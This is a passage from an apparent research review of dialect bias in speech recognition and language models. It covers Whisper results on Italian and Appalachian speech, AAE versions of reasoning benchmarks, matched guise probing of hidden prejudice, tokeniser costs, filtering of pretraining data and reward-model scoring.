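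Tests like these usually give each dialect a single score, which hides variation within the dialect, such as between Venice and its hinterland. In *Dialetto, ma Quanto Dialetto?*, Shim and Plank (2024) instead tested Whisper large-v3 on recordings from 223 places in Italy. The recordings came from a sound atlas in which people from each place say the same things in their local dialect. They used 15 sentences per place and prompted Whisper to write standard Italian.

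Shim and Plank scored the output as a translation instead of using word error rate, because they did not expect the dialect speech and the Italian text to line up word for word. Their main metric was chrF, which measures shared sequences of letters on a scale from 0 to 100. They also had a language model write ten paraphrases of each reference sentence, so that a program could get credit for "every day" when the reference had "per day". This is a sensible way to handle the problem found in the German test, although the paraphrases are all in standard Italian and may not cover constructions closer to the dialect.

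The median score was 62 in Tuscany and 24 in Sardinia. Shim and Plank measured the distance between dialects by comparing recordings of the same 20 words from each place. Whisper tended to do worse the more a place's dialect differed in sound from that of the best-scoring place, with a correlation between distance and score of −0.50 for chrF and −0.54 for BLEU. CODET had found a similar pattern around Tuscany in translation. Distance accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores, though, so many places did better or worse than their distance would suggest.

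Scores varied considerably within each dialect. They ranged from 32 to 58 across the 31 Venetian places, and from 52 to 72 even within Tuscany. The typical Venetian place scored slightly lower than the typical place in Abruzzo, but the best Venetian place scored higher than any in Abruzzo. A company that tested its product on one Venetian town could honestly report a result that would badly mislead people in another.

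Neighbouring places tended to have similar scores. When Shim and Plank hid the scores of some places and estimated them from those of surrounding places, their best method was typically off by 5.7 points, compared with 9.1 for copying the score of the nearest place. So a developer who can't record every village could still make a reasonable map of the scores. Some scores may overstate how well the system handles dialect, however, because earlier researchers noticed that speakers of Sicilian and some other varieties in this atlas mix in a lot of standard Italian.

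### A shifted vowel

Average scores do not show which sounds cause the mistakes. Lai, van Hell and Lipski (2025), in *Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, looked for those sounds in the English of southern Appalachia, a mountain region whose speech other Americans often look down on. People from eastern Tennessee and a comparison group from central Pennsylvania read aloud a version of "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" and the Rainbow Passage, a text phoneticians commonly use. The researchers ran the recordings through DARLA, a transcription tool for linguists, and examined only the vowels.

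DARLA made more vowel errors on the Tennessee speakers. The researchers attributed 50.2% of these errors to the Southern Vowel Shift, in which several vowels have moved towards one another's old positions. In the shifted pattern, "fist" sounds something like "feast" and "feast" something like "faced". A recogniser trained on mainstream American speech picks the nearest match, so it can mistake the vowel in a Tennessee speaker's "feast" for the one in "faced" and may then get the wrong word, although listeners used to the whole pattern hear "feast".

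This is good evidence about the cause of the errors but weak evidence about current products. The 50.2% is a share of vowel errors only, so it excludes errors in consonants, grammar and vocabulary. Serditova and Tang also point out that DARLA relies on an older kind of statistical model. In an earlier study, *The Role of Rhythm and Vowel Space in Speech Recognition* (2022), DARLA had high word error rates on both Southern speech (59.5%) and the Midland speech used for comparison (47.2%).

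Newer systems still have this problem. Coats, in *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* (2026), trained Whisper further on Southern conversations that fieldworkers had taped between 1969 and 1983. Errors on similar recordings fell by 37% on average, so the ordinary version of Whisper had been making many avoidable mistakes. Some of the gain may come from adapting to old tapes rather than to Southern speech.

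The Newcastle study gives more direct evidence that vowels still contribute to recognition errors. In preliminary work on a large archive of conversations from Tyneside, in north-east England, Serditova and Tang's team tried four systems, including Google's and a variant of Whisper. They chose the most accurate, a commercial service called Rev AI, and set it to British English. Its word error rate averaged 31.95%. Serditova and Tang then classified more than 3,000 of its errors by hand. Most came from pronunciation, especially local vowels and glottalisation (the catch in the throat that can replace a "t"), and the rest from local words and grammar. Acoustic measurements of selected vowels showed that small differences in how a speaker pronounced them also contributed to the errors.

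These proportions cover only the errors that the researchers could connect with the dialect. They left out mistakes caused by noise or overlapping speech, so we can't tell how much of the 32% is due to Newcastle English. There is also no matching set of conversations in standard southern English. Natural conversation is hard for any recogniser, so speakers of standard southern English would have had some of those errors too under the same conditions.

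### Whether the gap is closing

Absolute error rates have fallen for the dialect that researchers have studied most. The five commercial systems from 2020 averaged a 35% error rate on interviews with Black speakers. In 2024, Chang and colleagues cited a rate of 11.2% for Google's Universal Speech Model, which was trained on 12 million hours of YouTube audio, on Black speakers from the same collection. At the lower rate, someone dictating a message would need to correct a few words rather than rewrite it.

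The Google result shows at most that the number of errors for AAE speakers has fallen. It doesn't show whether the gap with white speakers has narrowed, because the 11.2% figure comes without a score for comparable white speakers. In 2020, Black speakers had 1.8 times as many errors as white speakers. That ratio would be unchanged if the newer model had an error rate of about 6% on white speakers, which is plausible for a strong recogniser.

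The evidence is thinner outside English. The Bavarian and Italian tests both found large differences with Whisper large-v3, but that model dates from 2023, so the results are a poor guide to how well a phone or subtitling service works at the end of 2026. Each test is also a single measurement and cannot show a trend. Platzgummer and colleagues describe a fine-tuned South Tyrolean system which shows that a project with suitable recordings can greatly reduce errors, but not that ordinary products have improved in the same way. To find out whether the gap is narrowing, someone would have to test each new generation of systems on the same dialect and standard recordings, preferably ones the developers had never seen. Until then, it is safer to say that dialect speakers get better transcripts than they did in 2020, at least in AAE, and that nobody has shown that the ratio is shrinking.

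### Reading aloud, talking and the cost of a mistake

The Bavarian speakers were professionals reading stories, and the Appalachian speakers were reading a fairy tale. Reading gives researchers clean recordings and, when everyone reads the same text, identical words to compare. It also removes much of what makes conversation hard for speech recognition, such as false starts and interruptions. When the text is in standard English, as in the Appalachian test, speakers can't use their own grammar or vocabulary, so the test measures only their accent.

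The way people talk can change test results considerably. *Phonological complexity, speech style, and individual differences influence ASR performance for Tarifit* (2026) reports a test of an Arabic-trained recogniser on Tarifit, a Berber language of northern Morocco that has no commercial recogniser. The system reliably got more words right when people spoke carefully and clearly, but it still had difficulty with words that began with a long consonant. Tarifit is not a dialect of Arabic, so the test does not measure a dialect gap in Arabic, but the effect of clear speech probably carries over to dialect recordings. If it does, error rates from professional readers are likely to be lower than those for everyday conversation. Interviews are closer to ordinary talk, although few people speak to a phone the way they speak to an interviewer.

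Recordings with reliable transcripts work well for finding which speakers a system misrecognises and, with enough phonetic work, on which sounds. They are much less useful for judging how serious the mistakes are, because word error rate counts every word equally. In medicine, a patient may answer yes or no with sounds such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which a transcriber might leave out. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* (2026), a review of research on clinical transcription, cites tests in which Google's and Amazon's systems failed on more than 90% of such sounds. The review also reports that commercial systems often misrecognised or invented filler words, and did so disproportionately for Black speakers. Common errors in radiology include confusing left with right, a one-word mistake that adds half a percentage point to the error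 rate of a 200-word report.

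## Experiments that put the same question to a chatbot in two varieties

Researchers can type the same question to a chatbot in a standard variety and in a dialect, which avoids the differences in microphones and background noise that complicate tests on recorded speech. If the two versions mean the same thing, any consistent difference between the answers must come from the form of the question. Most of these experiments test either whether the chatbot gets fewer answers right in the dialect or whether it judges the writer more harshly.

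### Reasoning questions in African American English

Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, built a set of 1,216 paired questions, ReDial. They took questions in standard English from seven existing tests and hired 13 speakers of African American English (AAE) to rewrite them. These are parts of one maths problem:

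| Standard English | AAE |
|---|---|
| "John is raising money for a school trip." | "John been raisin' money fo' a school trip." |
| "He has applied for help from the school" | "He done ask the school fo' help" |
| "How much money is John missing" | "How much money John be missin'" |

The trip costs $300, the school pays half and John has $50, so he needs another $100 in either version. Because each question has a known answer, nobody has to judge which reply is better.

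The other questions cover algorithms, logic and planning. For an algorithm question, the chatbot has to write a short program, which the researchers test by running it. For a logic question, it has to work out what follows from a few premises. For a planning question, it gets a list of the steps in a job, how long each takes and which steps must come before others, and has to find the shortest possible total time. In one example, a first fishing trip takes 80 minutes if someone can buy the rod and the bait at the same time.

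The rewriters had to make each question sound natural to AAE speakers without changing numbers, names or code. Those who rewrote the programming questions had a background in computer science. A second AAE speaker checked every rewrite for naturalness, and people who did not speak AAE checked that no essential information was missing.

Lin and colleagues tested 13 models in late 2024. All of them did worse in AAE, and the drop was statistically significant for every model except Llama 3 8B. The table shows average accuracy when the models received the questions without extra instructions. (The paper's summary swaps the labels for mathematics and logic, so the figures here follow its detailed results.)

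| Task | Standard English | AAE | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 63.2% | 56.3% | 11% |
| Mathematics | 76.8% | 70.6% | 8% |
| Logic | 62.2% | 56.4% | 9% |
| Planning | 30.2% | 21.2% | 30% |
| All | 59.7% | 52.9% | 11% |

OpenAI's GPT-4o had one of the largest drops, from 83.2% to 71.6%. Planning questions make up a fifth of the set but account for about four-fifths of this drop, because GPT-4o's score on them fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the researchers told it to think step by step, its planning score in AAE rose to 66.2%, and its overall gap shrank from 11.6 points to 4.3. The size of this recovery suggests that GPT-4o could understand the AAE questions but that their wording made it less likely to work through the steps before answering. OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it answers without being told to, had a smaller drop, from 89.2% to 86.6%.

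Llama 3.1 70B scored 92% on one set of maths problems in AAE but only 68% in standard English, an odd result that also suggests wording affects how a model works through a task. The model is unlikely to interpret AAE more accurately than standard English, but the reworded instructions may have prompted it to show more of its working.

Other mistakes do look like misunderstandings. When an AAE prompt specified a function's name, GPT-4o treated this as a general remark. In the AAE version of a maths problem about how many more films than books a series had, the model was distracted by the number of films someone had watched, which it ignored in the standard version.

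### The 2026 rerun

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the test with eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are their overall scores when they reasoned step by step:

| Model | Standard English | AAE | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Mini | 90.1% | 86.7% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 3 (larger model) | 92.3% | 87.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | 1.5 |
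| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7% | 65.1% | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% | 59.7% | 4.2 |

GPT-5.5 did worse in AAE than in standard English on all four kinds of question. Its score fell from 96.4% to 92.9% in planning, from 80.4% to 76.8% in logic, from 93.6% to 90.4% in algorithms and from 94.0% to 92.0% in mathematics. Without step-by-step reasoning, its overall score was 63.3% in standard English and 59.6% in AAE.

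Three points is about 37 questions out of 1,200, which a single user might never notice. The gap looks larger as a ratio of errors, because GPT-5.5 got 12.0% of the AAE questions wrong and 8.9% of the standard ones, or about a third more. In 2024, GPT-4o with step-by-step reasoning made about a quarter more errors in AAE. GPT-5.5's gap is therefore smaller than GPT-4o's in percentage points but larger as a ratio.

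This comparison can't show a trend because Yang changed the test. The new version uses multiple-choice questions, omits duplicates and requires answers to the planning questions in seconds, which makes those questions harder. Yang also corrected grammar and capitalization in some source questions, which may have helped the standard versions more than the AAE ones. The rerun does show that a strong 2026 model still makes more mistakes when asked in AAE, though newer models may do better.

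### Dialect, misspelling and informality

Perhaps any unusual spelling would do as much damage as AAE. Lin and colleagues checked this by adding typing errors to the standard questions until the models found the text as hard to predict as the AAE versions. The larger models still did worse on AAE. Yang made a similar comparison with nine smaller models. They lost 3.1 points on AAE, but at most 1.2 on text with scrambled letters or odd capitals or on translations into other languages. (Yang also looked for the source of the gap in the models' tokenisers and training.)

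Informality is harder to rule out. The standard questions are in formal exam prose, while many of the AAE versions are chatty. One programming question in AAE includes the phrase "Aight, Listen" and adds a friendly comment on each example. A third version in informal standard English would separate the effect of dialect from that of informality, but neither study included one.

Lin and colleagues regard conversational style as part of the dialect. Several of the words that best distinguished the AAE questions from the standard ones came from everyday phrases, such as "wrap it up" where the standard version has "encode the answer". The frequency of the distinguishing words correlated somewhat more strongly with GPT-4o's losses (−0.32) than a list of well-known AAE features did (−0.26). But many Americans who don't speak AAE would also say "wrap it up". ReDial is therefore good evidence that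 people who type the way the rewriters did get worse answers, but weaker evidence that AAE grammar is the reason.

### Telling one English from another

A chatbot may also need to know which variety it is reading. A British customer who asks a shopping assistant for red pants wants underwear, while an American wants trousers. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce a test of 17 models on nine national varieties of English, including Indian, Nigerian, Irish and Philippine English. Several of the others, such as Canadian and Australian English, are standard varieties with their own dictionaries and publishers, but one version of the test adds non-standard grammar such as "youse".

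The researchers had language models generate conversations in American English and convert them into the other varieties, using rules that native speakers had checked. The tested models were given one to eight exchanges and asked to choose the variety from a list. In a separate task, they were asked to choose the reply that best suited the user's variety. This second task measures whether a model can recognise suitable dialect output, which is easier to score than the model's own writing but is a different skill.

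Even the best models, including Claude Opus 4.1, were right only about 70% of the time on either task. Qwen3 8B identified the variety in about a third of cases, hardly better than the 31% it would have scored on average by answering "British" every time.

The models had particular trouble identifying Canadian English. Claude Opus 4.1 identified it correctly 33% of the time and called it American almost as often (31%). DeepSeek-R1 was right 37% of the time and GPT-OSS 120B 31%. Qwen3 235B was right only 15% of the time and called 69% of the Canadian conversations American. Canadians write "colour" like the British but "organize" like the Americans, so a short conversation may not contain enough evidence to identify the variety. Oh and colleagues allowed for this by accepting more than one answer when every feature of a conversation also fitted another variety.

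All 17 models date from 2025, so the best current chatbots may score higher. It is also unclear how much a wrong label matters. Oh and colleagues argue that misidentifying a variety leads to later mistakes, which is plausible for "pants", but they tested only the labelling. Someone who asks in Canadian English how to boil an egg will get the same good advice from a chatbot that mistakes her for an American.

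### Judging the writer

A chatbot could answer every question asked in AAE correctly and still rate AAE speakers lower than other people. Sociolinguists have long used the matched guise technique to study such attitudes in people. Participants hear a passage spoken in two accents or languages and rate the speakers on traits such as intelligence. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the technique to language models and called it matched guise probing.

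Researchers give a model a short text, often a tweet, in either African American English (AAE) or standard English, within a prompt about what the writer is like. In one pair, bad dreams "be feelin too real" in the AAE text and "feel too real" in the standard version. The researchers then compare the probabilities the model assigns to various adjectives for each writer. The prompt never mentions race. The results were much the same whether the two texts had the same meaning or differed, as tweets by different people usually do.

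Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models from five families, including GPT-4, using adjectives from a series of studies, begun in 1933, of Americans' stereotypes about racial groups. The adjectives GPT-4 associated most strongly with writers of African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". A company that checked GPT-4 only by asking about named groups would have missed its negative associations with AAE writers.

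The models also assigned AAE speakers less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials for first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAE. According to Hofmann and colleagues, training with human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots polite and helpful, did not remove the prejudice. It mainly improved the models' explicit statements about African Americans, which widened the gap between those statements and the hidden bias against AAE speakers.

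Hofmann and colleagues describe the hidden stereotypes as more negative than any researchers have recorded in people, including those from 1933. The comparison is less fair than it sounds, because the people in those studies described a named group, while the models described the writers of particular texts. A fairer test would ask people to describe the writers of the same tweets.

The evidence that the models were responding to AAE itself is stronger. Each of eight features, including "be" for habitual actions, "ain't" and the omission of "is", triggered negative stereotypes on its own, and text with more of these features triggered stronger stereotypes. The researchers also tested whether the cause was a general bias against dialects, or against any departure from standard English, and concluded that neither could adequately explain the results.

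### Retests and a German counterpart

*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) tested three later models on 2,019 pairs of tweets. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small OpenAI model listed as GPT-4.0-mini. Each model rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness. The tweets in African American English scored lower for intelligence, politeness and articulation and higher for aggression.

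The gap widened when the models saw both tweets of a pair together. Kondapally and colleagues consider side-by-side comparison closer to uses such as ranking job applicants, and argue that tests on one text at a time may understate the problem. But other versions of Llama did not consistently show more bias in side-by-side comparisons. Further training Llama 3.1 8B to give both tweets the same score reduced the bias on some traits, but did not reliably reduce it in side-by-side ratings.

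Naming the dialect in the prompt made the ratings more biased. This seems to conflict with the finding that GPT-4 was complimentary when asked openly about African Americans, but the tests differ. Kondapally and colleagues labelled a tweet as AAE, whereas Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people and showed no dialect. *Aligning to What?* (2025), a study of training with human feedback that also used matched guise probing, conflicts with the GPT-4 finding more directly. All of its models associated African Americans with unfavourable traits even when the prompt named the group. So the prejudice against AAE has now appeared in several generations of models, but training may mask it in only some of them.

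A 2025 study by Bui and colleagues, separate from the test of Mainz vocabulary, examined German. As Kondapally and colleagues summarise it, the models described writers of certain German dialects more negatively than people who wrote the same thing in Standard German. German dialects mark region much more than race, so this suggests that American racism is not the only source of the problem and that models also pick up snobbery about regional speech.

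### Replies to dialect speakers

A chatbot that talks down to its user is a more common risk than one asked to rate a stranger's character from a tweet. Fleisig and colleagues tested for this in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024). They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 informal messages that native speakers had written in ten varieties of English, and examined the open-ended replies. Kondapally and colleagues report that the two models treated the varieties differently, and that replies were worse partly because the models did not fully understand some varieties. Lin and colleagues report that dialect speakers perceived the replies to dialect messages as more negative than replies to standard English.

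Fleisig and colleagues' study is closer to ordinary chatbot use than matched guise probing is, but less controlled. Messages from different people differ in more than dialect, so a worse reply may have other causes. The speakers' own reactions matter here, unlike with a maths answer, because an accurate reply can still be condescending, and the person it addresses is well placed to notice.

The two models in that study are now old, but Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) still cite it in *DiaLLM* for the observation that chatbots understand dialect but answer in standard American English. The evidence on how chatbots treat dialect speakers comes from older models than the evidence on accuracy. The retest by Kondapally and colleagues used models from 2024, while Yang's included GPT-5.5.

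### Dialect made by rule

Paying speakers to rewrite questions is expensive, so many researchers convert standard text automatically. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), for example, a language model guided by 13 rules converted 2,850 multiple-choice questions into AAE. One rule turns "get inside!" into "Get yo'ass inside!" The construction exists in AAE, but few people would use it in a question about logic.

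Converted text can be much stranger than that. Oh and colleagues give an example from Trans-EnV, an earlier system, whose attempt at Irish English produced "Thou have any tips for keeping sheets neat and accessible?" Like many such systems, Trans-EnV relied on eWAVE, an atlas of grammatical features in 77 varieties of English. When Oh and colleagues had native speakers rate the features again, only 34% of the ratings matched the atlas. Applying many features at once makes the text even less natural, because real speakers use only some of them in any one sentence.

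For AAE, such unnatural text seems to understate the dialect gap rather than exaggerate it. Lin and colleagues used rules to add AAE features to the standard questions and retested five models. The more features they added, the worse the models did, but for four of the five, the losses were smaller than on the questions that people had rewritten. Benchmarks made with rules may therefore make chatbots look better at AAE than they are.

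Oh and colleagues tried to fix the problem by having native speakers check the rules and by adding local vocabulary and spelling. Native speakers preferred the results to Trans-EnV's about 99% of the time, but the generated conversations still seem more regular than real ones. After training on some of them, Qwen3 8B correctly identified the variety in 75% to 99% of new generated conversations, depending on their length and the version of the test. Its accuracy on real conversations and letters was only 58%, up from 39% before training.

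Human rewriting has weaknesses too. The 11 of ReDial's 13 rewriters who gave some personal details were aged 23 to 35, all had university degrees and nine were men. Only one person rewrote each question, so some of what looks like AAE may be one writer's habits. In the pairs of tweets, the AAE versions are real, but paid online workers wrote the standard ones and may have changed more than the dialect. Yang would like parallel texts from native speakers of more dialects, checked by their communities.

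### English, and mostly one dialect of it

Painter and colleagues note that research on English dialects has concentrated on AAE, with much less on Australian, Indian or Northern British English. Lin and colleagues chose AAE because it has many speakers and they face discrimination, but accept that their results may not apply to other dialects. AAE shares most of its vocabulary with standard English and appears widely online. A model that loses three points on AAE could lose far more on a dialect with less written text, as the scores on Mainz vocabulary suggest.

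The method would also work in languages other than English. The question about John's school trip could be asked just as well in Bavarian or Moroccan Arabic, and the answer would still be $100. The hard parts are finding speakers to rewrite over a thousand questions and agreeing on how to spell the dialect.

### From the laboratory to a working product

Matched guise probing reveals associations that could affect a model's decisions, but it doesn't show that they do. No ordinary product asks a model to complete the sentence "A person who says this is". Hofmann and colleagues tried to get closer to real decisions with hypothetical jobs and trials, and Kondapally and colleagues with side-by-side comparisons, but both tests still differ from how models are used in practice. A recruiter gives a model a CV, which an AAE speaker will usually have written in standard English, and the qualifications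 it lists may outweigh any impression left by the writing. The risk is greater where people write or talk as they normally do, for example in a recorded interview or a message to a landlord.

Accuracy results carry over more easily, because a wrong answer is wrong in any setting. Lin and colleagues asked the models questions without elaborate instructions, to match the way most people use a chatbot. Telling the models to rephrase each question in standard English before answering generally raised scores, but the AAE scores were still lower than those for standard questions without the extra step. The models also produced more text, which made them more expensive to run. Commercial products may add instructions or filters, and Yang warns that closed systems may behave differently from the models whose inner workings researchers can inspect.

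Real users can also try again, which these tests don't allow. An AAE speaker who gets a strange answer about John's school trip can rephrase the question, perhaps in standard English, and may well get the right answer. The benchmark would count only the first answer, and it can't measure the effort of asking twice.

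## Where the gap arises and what narrows it

Several stages of building a language model can put dialect speakers at a disadvantage. Developers first collect text, mostly from the web, and filter it, and this text may contain little dialect. A tokeniser then cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, and it may split dialect words awkwardly. During pretraining, the model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and it may learn less from dialect words. Developers then train the model further to give answers that people like, which may teach it to avoid dialect words. Researchers have found signs of a disadvantage at every stage, but they know far less about how much each stage contributes to the wrong answers users get.

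### The text that models learn from

Schools taught whole populations to write one standard variety of their language, and publishers printed books in it. Platzgummer and colleagues, drawing on the linguist Schneider, argue that language models depend on this history because it produced huge amounts of text regular enough for a program to predict. Textbooks, academic papers and technical documentation are still mostly in the standard variety. A model trained on them will tend to explain things in that variety, even when the question is in dialect.

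The shortage is harder to fix for dialects that have no language code. Bavarian and Upper Saxon have ISO codes, so developers can find text in them through catalogues such as OPUS and the Virtual Language Observatory. South Tyrolean has no code, so a developer can't easily tell whether a Bavarian collection includes any. The big multilingual test collections still leave out Bavarian, though, so having a code doesn't guarantee inclusion.

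*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured how much African American English (AAE) appears in 12 mostly English pretraining datasets. An automatic classifier labelled 0.07% of the documents in C4, a widely used dataset, as AAE. The share ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages, to 0.18% in a sample of RedPajama-v2, which has relatively little filtering.

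Even these figures are probably too high. Three AAE speakers checked a sample of the labelled texts from C4 and found AAE features in fewer than half. The classifier did worst on the texts it labelled with the most confidence, of which only 23% had any AAE features. Many of the mislabelled documents were lists of search terms or of artists such as Lil Wayne.

Filtering then removes some of the little AAE there is. The standard version of C4 omits pages containing any term on a block list, which removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled AAE. Omitting "is", as in "he running", was the most common AAE feature before this step and much rarer afterwards. Deas and colleagues tested 16 other automatic filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream English than AAE.

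Turning off the filters would not produce a good sample of AAE either. Some of the AAE texts were hip-hop lyrics, and others came from companies' social media accounts. Deas and colleagues estimate that more than a quarter of the AAE texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, although their annotators hardly agreed on which ones.

Better filters could recover some useful text. *KréyoLID* (2025), a study of creole languages, applied a new filter to documents that an earlier one had removed from FineWeb-2, a multilingual web collection. The recovered documents nearly doubled the amount of Haitian and Mauritian Creole. For Lesser Antillean Creole, they outnumbered the usable documents in the original selection by more than nine to one. Creoles are languages rather than dialects, but the same method might work for dialects that people write online, though it can't help with those that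 hardly anyone writes.

### How a tokeniser splits dialect words

The most common kind of tokeniser builds its vocabulary from a large body of text. It starts with single characters, joins the most frequent adjacent pair, and repeats this many thousands of times. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay split into several. In an example from Yang, "building" is a single token but "buildin'" is split into "build", "in" and the apostrophe.

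Companies that sell access to language models often charge by the token, so the same content costs more in a variety that needs more tokens. It also takes up more of the context window, the limited number of tokens a model can process at once, which leaves less room for the rest of the conversation. As *The African Language Tax* (2026) explains, users can't reduce the number of tokens without switching models.

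The same study cites earlier work in which one language needed up to about fifteen times as many tokens as another for the same meaning. *Crowdsourcing Piedmontese to Test LLMs on Non-Standard Orthography* (2026) found that Piedmontese, Haugen's example of a distinct language treated as a dialect, needed more tokens relative to English than the other languages compared. Commercial models were no better than open-weight ones. A tokeniser trained on Piedmontese needed fewer tokens, but Platzgummer and colleagues note that a finished model needs a lot of further training to work with a new tokeniser.

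Within English the differences are much smaller. Yang compared seven tokenisers, from GPT-2's to GPT-5's, on pairs of tweets in AAE and standard English. The AAE versions needed about 0.07 more tokens per word on average, which is about 5% more if standard English takes 1.3 tokens per word. This might matter to a business processing millions of messages, but hardly to someone asking a single question.

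A more serious worry is that splitting words into more tokens makes models less accurate. *The Token Tax* (2025) compared ten models on five subjects in a range of languages. In all 50 combinations of model and subject, accuracy tended to be lower in languages that needed more tokens per word, though only 24 of these relationships were statistically significant. Those languages also tend to have less training text, which could explain both the extra tokens and the lower accuracy.

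Kanjirangat, Samardžić and colleagues (2025), in *Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks*, found that the effect of tokenisation depends on the task. For two of their three models, a higher number of tokens relative to English correlated strongly with poor results at picking out the exact words that answered a question. The correlation was weaker for sorting texts by topic. The same two models were better at identifying dialects that the tokeniser split more. Kanjirangat and colleagues suggest that odd fragments reveal a text's dialect, even if the model makes little sense of them.

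Indian and Singaporean English are also evidence against a simple link between token counts and the gap. Yang used texts that a program had converted from standard American English into five other varieties. The AAE, Appalachian and Chicano versions typically needed more tokens than the originals, but the Indian and Singaporean versions needed fewer. Yet these two were the hardest for the models to predict. On perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, the Singaporean texts scored 4.9 times as high as the originals and the Indian texts 4.0 times, compared with 3.1 for AAE. The converted texts may be stranger than real Singaporean writing, but they show that a text can need few tokens and still be unfamiliar to a model.

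Yang also notes that the varieties' ranking by token count loosely follows their speakers' household incomes in the United States. With only five varieties, this could easily be a coincidence, and Kantharuban and colleagues found that wealth poorly predicts the dialect gap.

### Testing the tokeniser and the training

Yang tested whether the tokeniser causes the accuracy gap by having models read questions letter by letter, which is possible because a tokeniser's vocabulary normally includes single characters. Yang gave nine fairly small models the ReDial questions in this form, in both AAE and standard English, and changed nothing else about the models. If the way tokenisers split words like "buildin'" caused the gap, spelling everything out should have reduced it.

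It didn't do so consistently. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, a split that could easily arise by chance. In 93% of pairs, the models' predictions of what came next were also less certain for the AAE version than for the standard one, whichever way Yang split the text. So the gap seems to come at least partly from what the models have learned.

This doesn't rule out the tokeniser as a cause of the gap. All nine models had learned from text split in the usual way, which may have affected how well they learned AAE. Testing this would mean training models from scratch on the same text with different tokenisers, which is far more expensive.

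Yang next examined how models learn from each variety. During training, each text changes the model's internal settings slightly, in a direction that makes that text easier to predict. Yang calculated these changes for nine models without applying them. One might expect two versions of the same maths problem to produce similar changes, since the maths is the same. The table shows how similar the changes were, on average, to the change from a standard question, where 1 would mean the same direction.

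| Text compared with the standard question | Similarity |
|---|---|
| A different question in standard English | 0.57 |
| The same question with 5% of characters swapped | 0.50 |
| The same question with 5% extra characters | 0.47 |
| The same question with 15% of characters missing | 0.36 |
| The same question in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same question with random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same question with alternating capitals | 0.29 |

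A question in standard English was less similar to its African American English (AAE) version than to a completely different question in standard English. Yang concludes that changing the dialect disrupts learning more than changing the subject. If so, a model that learns something from a text in standard English may not become equally good at it in AAE.

The results for random capitals make this harder to interpret. Random capitals changed the training signal about as much as AAE did, but the same kinds of models lost much less accuracy on them than on AAE. The different questions also came from the same benchmark and shared its formal style, which would make them look alike. Across all nine models, the similarity between the two versions of a question was almost unrelated to whether a model answered both correctly. The experiment is good evidence that models process AAE as unusual text,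 but weak evidence that this causes the wrong answers. Yang trained no models and accepts that the study can't identify when in training the gap appears.

### Models that score answers

After pretraining, many developers use a reward model to make a chatbot more helpful. People choose the answer they prefer from each pair, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and its scores guide the chatbot's training. If a reward model gives answers in dialect lower scores, the chatbot may learn to avoid dialect.

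Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rules to convert all of the text into AAE and checked whether the models still scored the better answer higher. Every model scored the better answer higher less often in AAE, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, for example, the reward model scored a refusal higher, but when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored an answer that gave the PIN as "1234" higher.

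All 17 models also gave higher scores to standard English replies than to AAE replies, even when the user had written in AAE. A chatbot trained on these scores would learn to answer AAE speakers in standard English. This may partly explain why chatbots that can read a dialect seldom write it.

The evidence that reward models generally score AAE lower is weaker, because the rules used to convert text into AAE can produce unnatural text, for which a lower score may be justified. Mire and colleagues also had the models score 2,365 pairs of texts written by people. Six models tended to score standard English higher, nine tended to score AAE higher, and two showed no clear difference.

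Yang's results for ten newer reward models were mixed too. Yang kept the answer the same and changed only the dialect of the question. On average, the models scored the answer higher when programming questions were in standard English and when logic and planning questions were in AAE. The differences were small, and for maths they could have been due to chance. The models also scored single words or fragments as answers to "what is the greatest thing ever?". They gave higher scores to those found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna", than to those found only in standard texts, such as "regardless".

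These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Mire and colleagues changed the dialect of the answers as well. A reward model's scores may depend little on how a user writes and still be higher for replies in the standard variety. Neither study supports the idea that reward models simply penalise every dialect word.

### Training a speech recogniser on a dialect

The most striking improvement so far is a South Tyrolean version of Whisper, which cut the word error rate from 56% to 12%. In *Speech transcription from South Tyrolean Dialect to Standard German with Whisper*, Ducceschi and Franzini (2025) trained it on a small collection of recordings with Standard German transcripts, some real and some synthetic. The system also scored 86 BLEU, which is very high for a task resembling translation, perhaps partly because the test sentences were similar to the training material.

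The recordings are hard to get because archives and broadcasters own many of them. *South Tyrolean Dialect-to-Standard Speech Translation* (2026) describes an exchange in which local partners provide their recordings and get automatic transcripts in return. The collection had grown to just over 13 hours by May 2026. That is far less than the data used to train a commercial recogniser, but many regional archives could collect as much. The transcripts are in Standard German because local people have little use for transcripts in dialect, which has no settled spelling.

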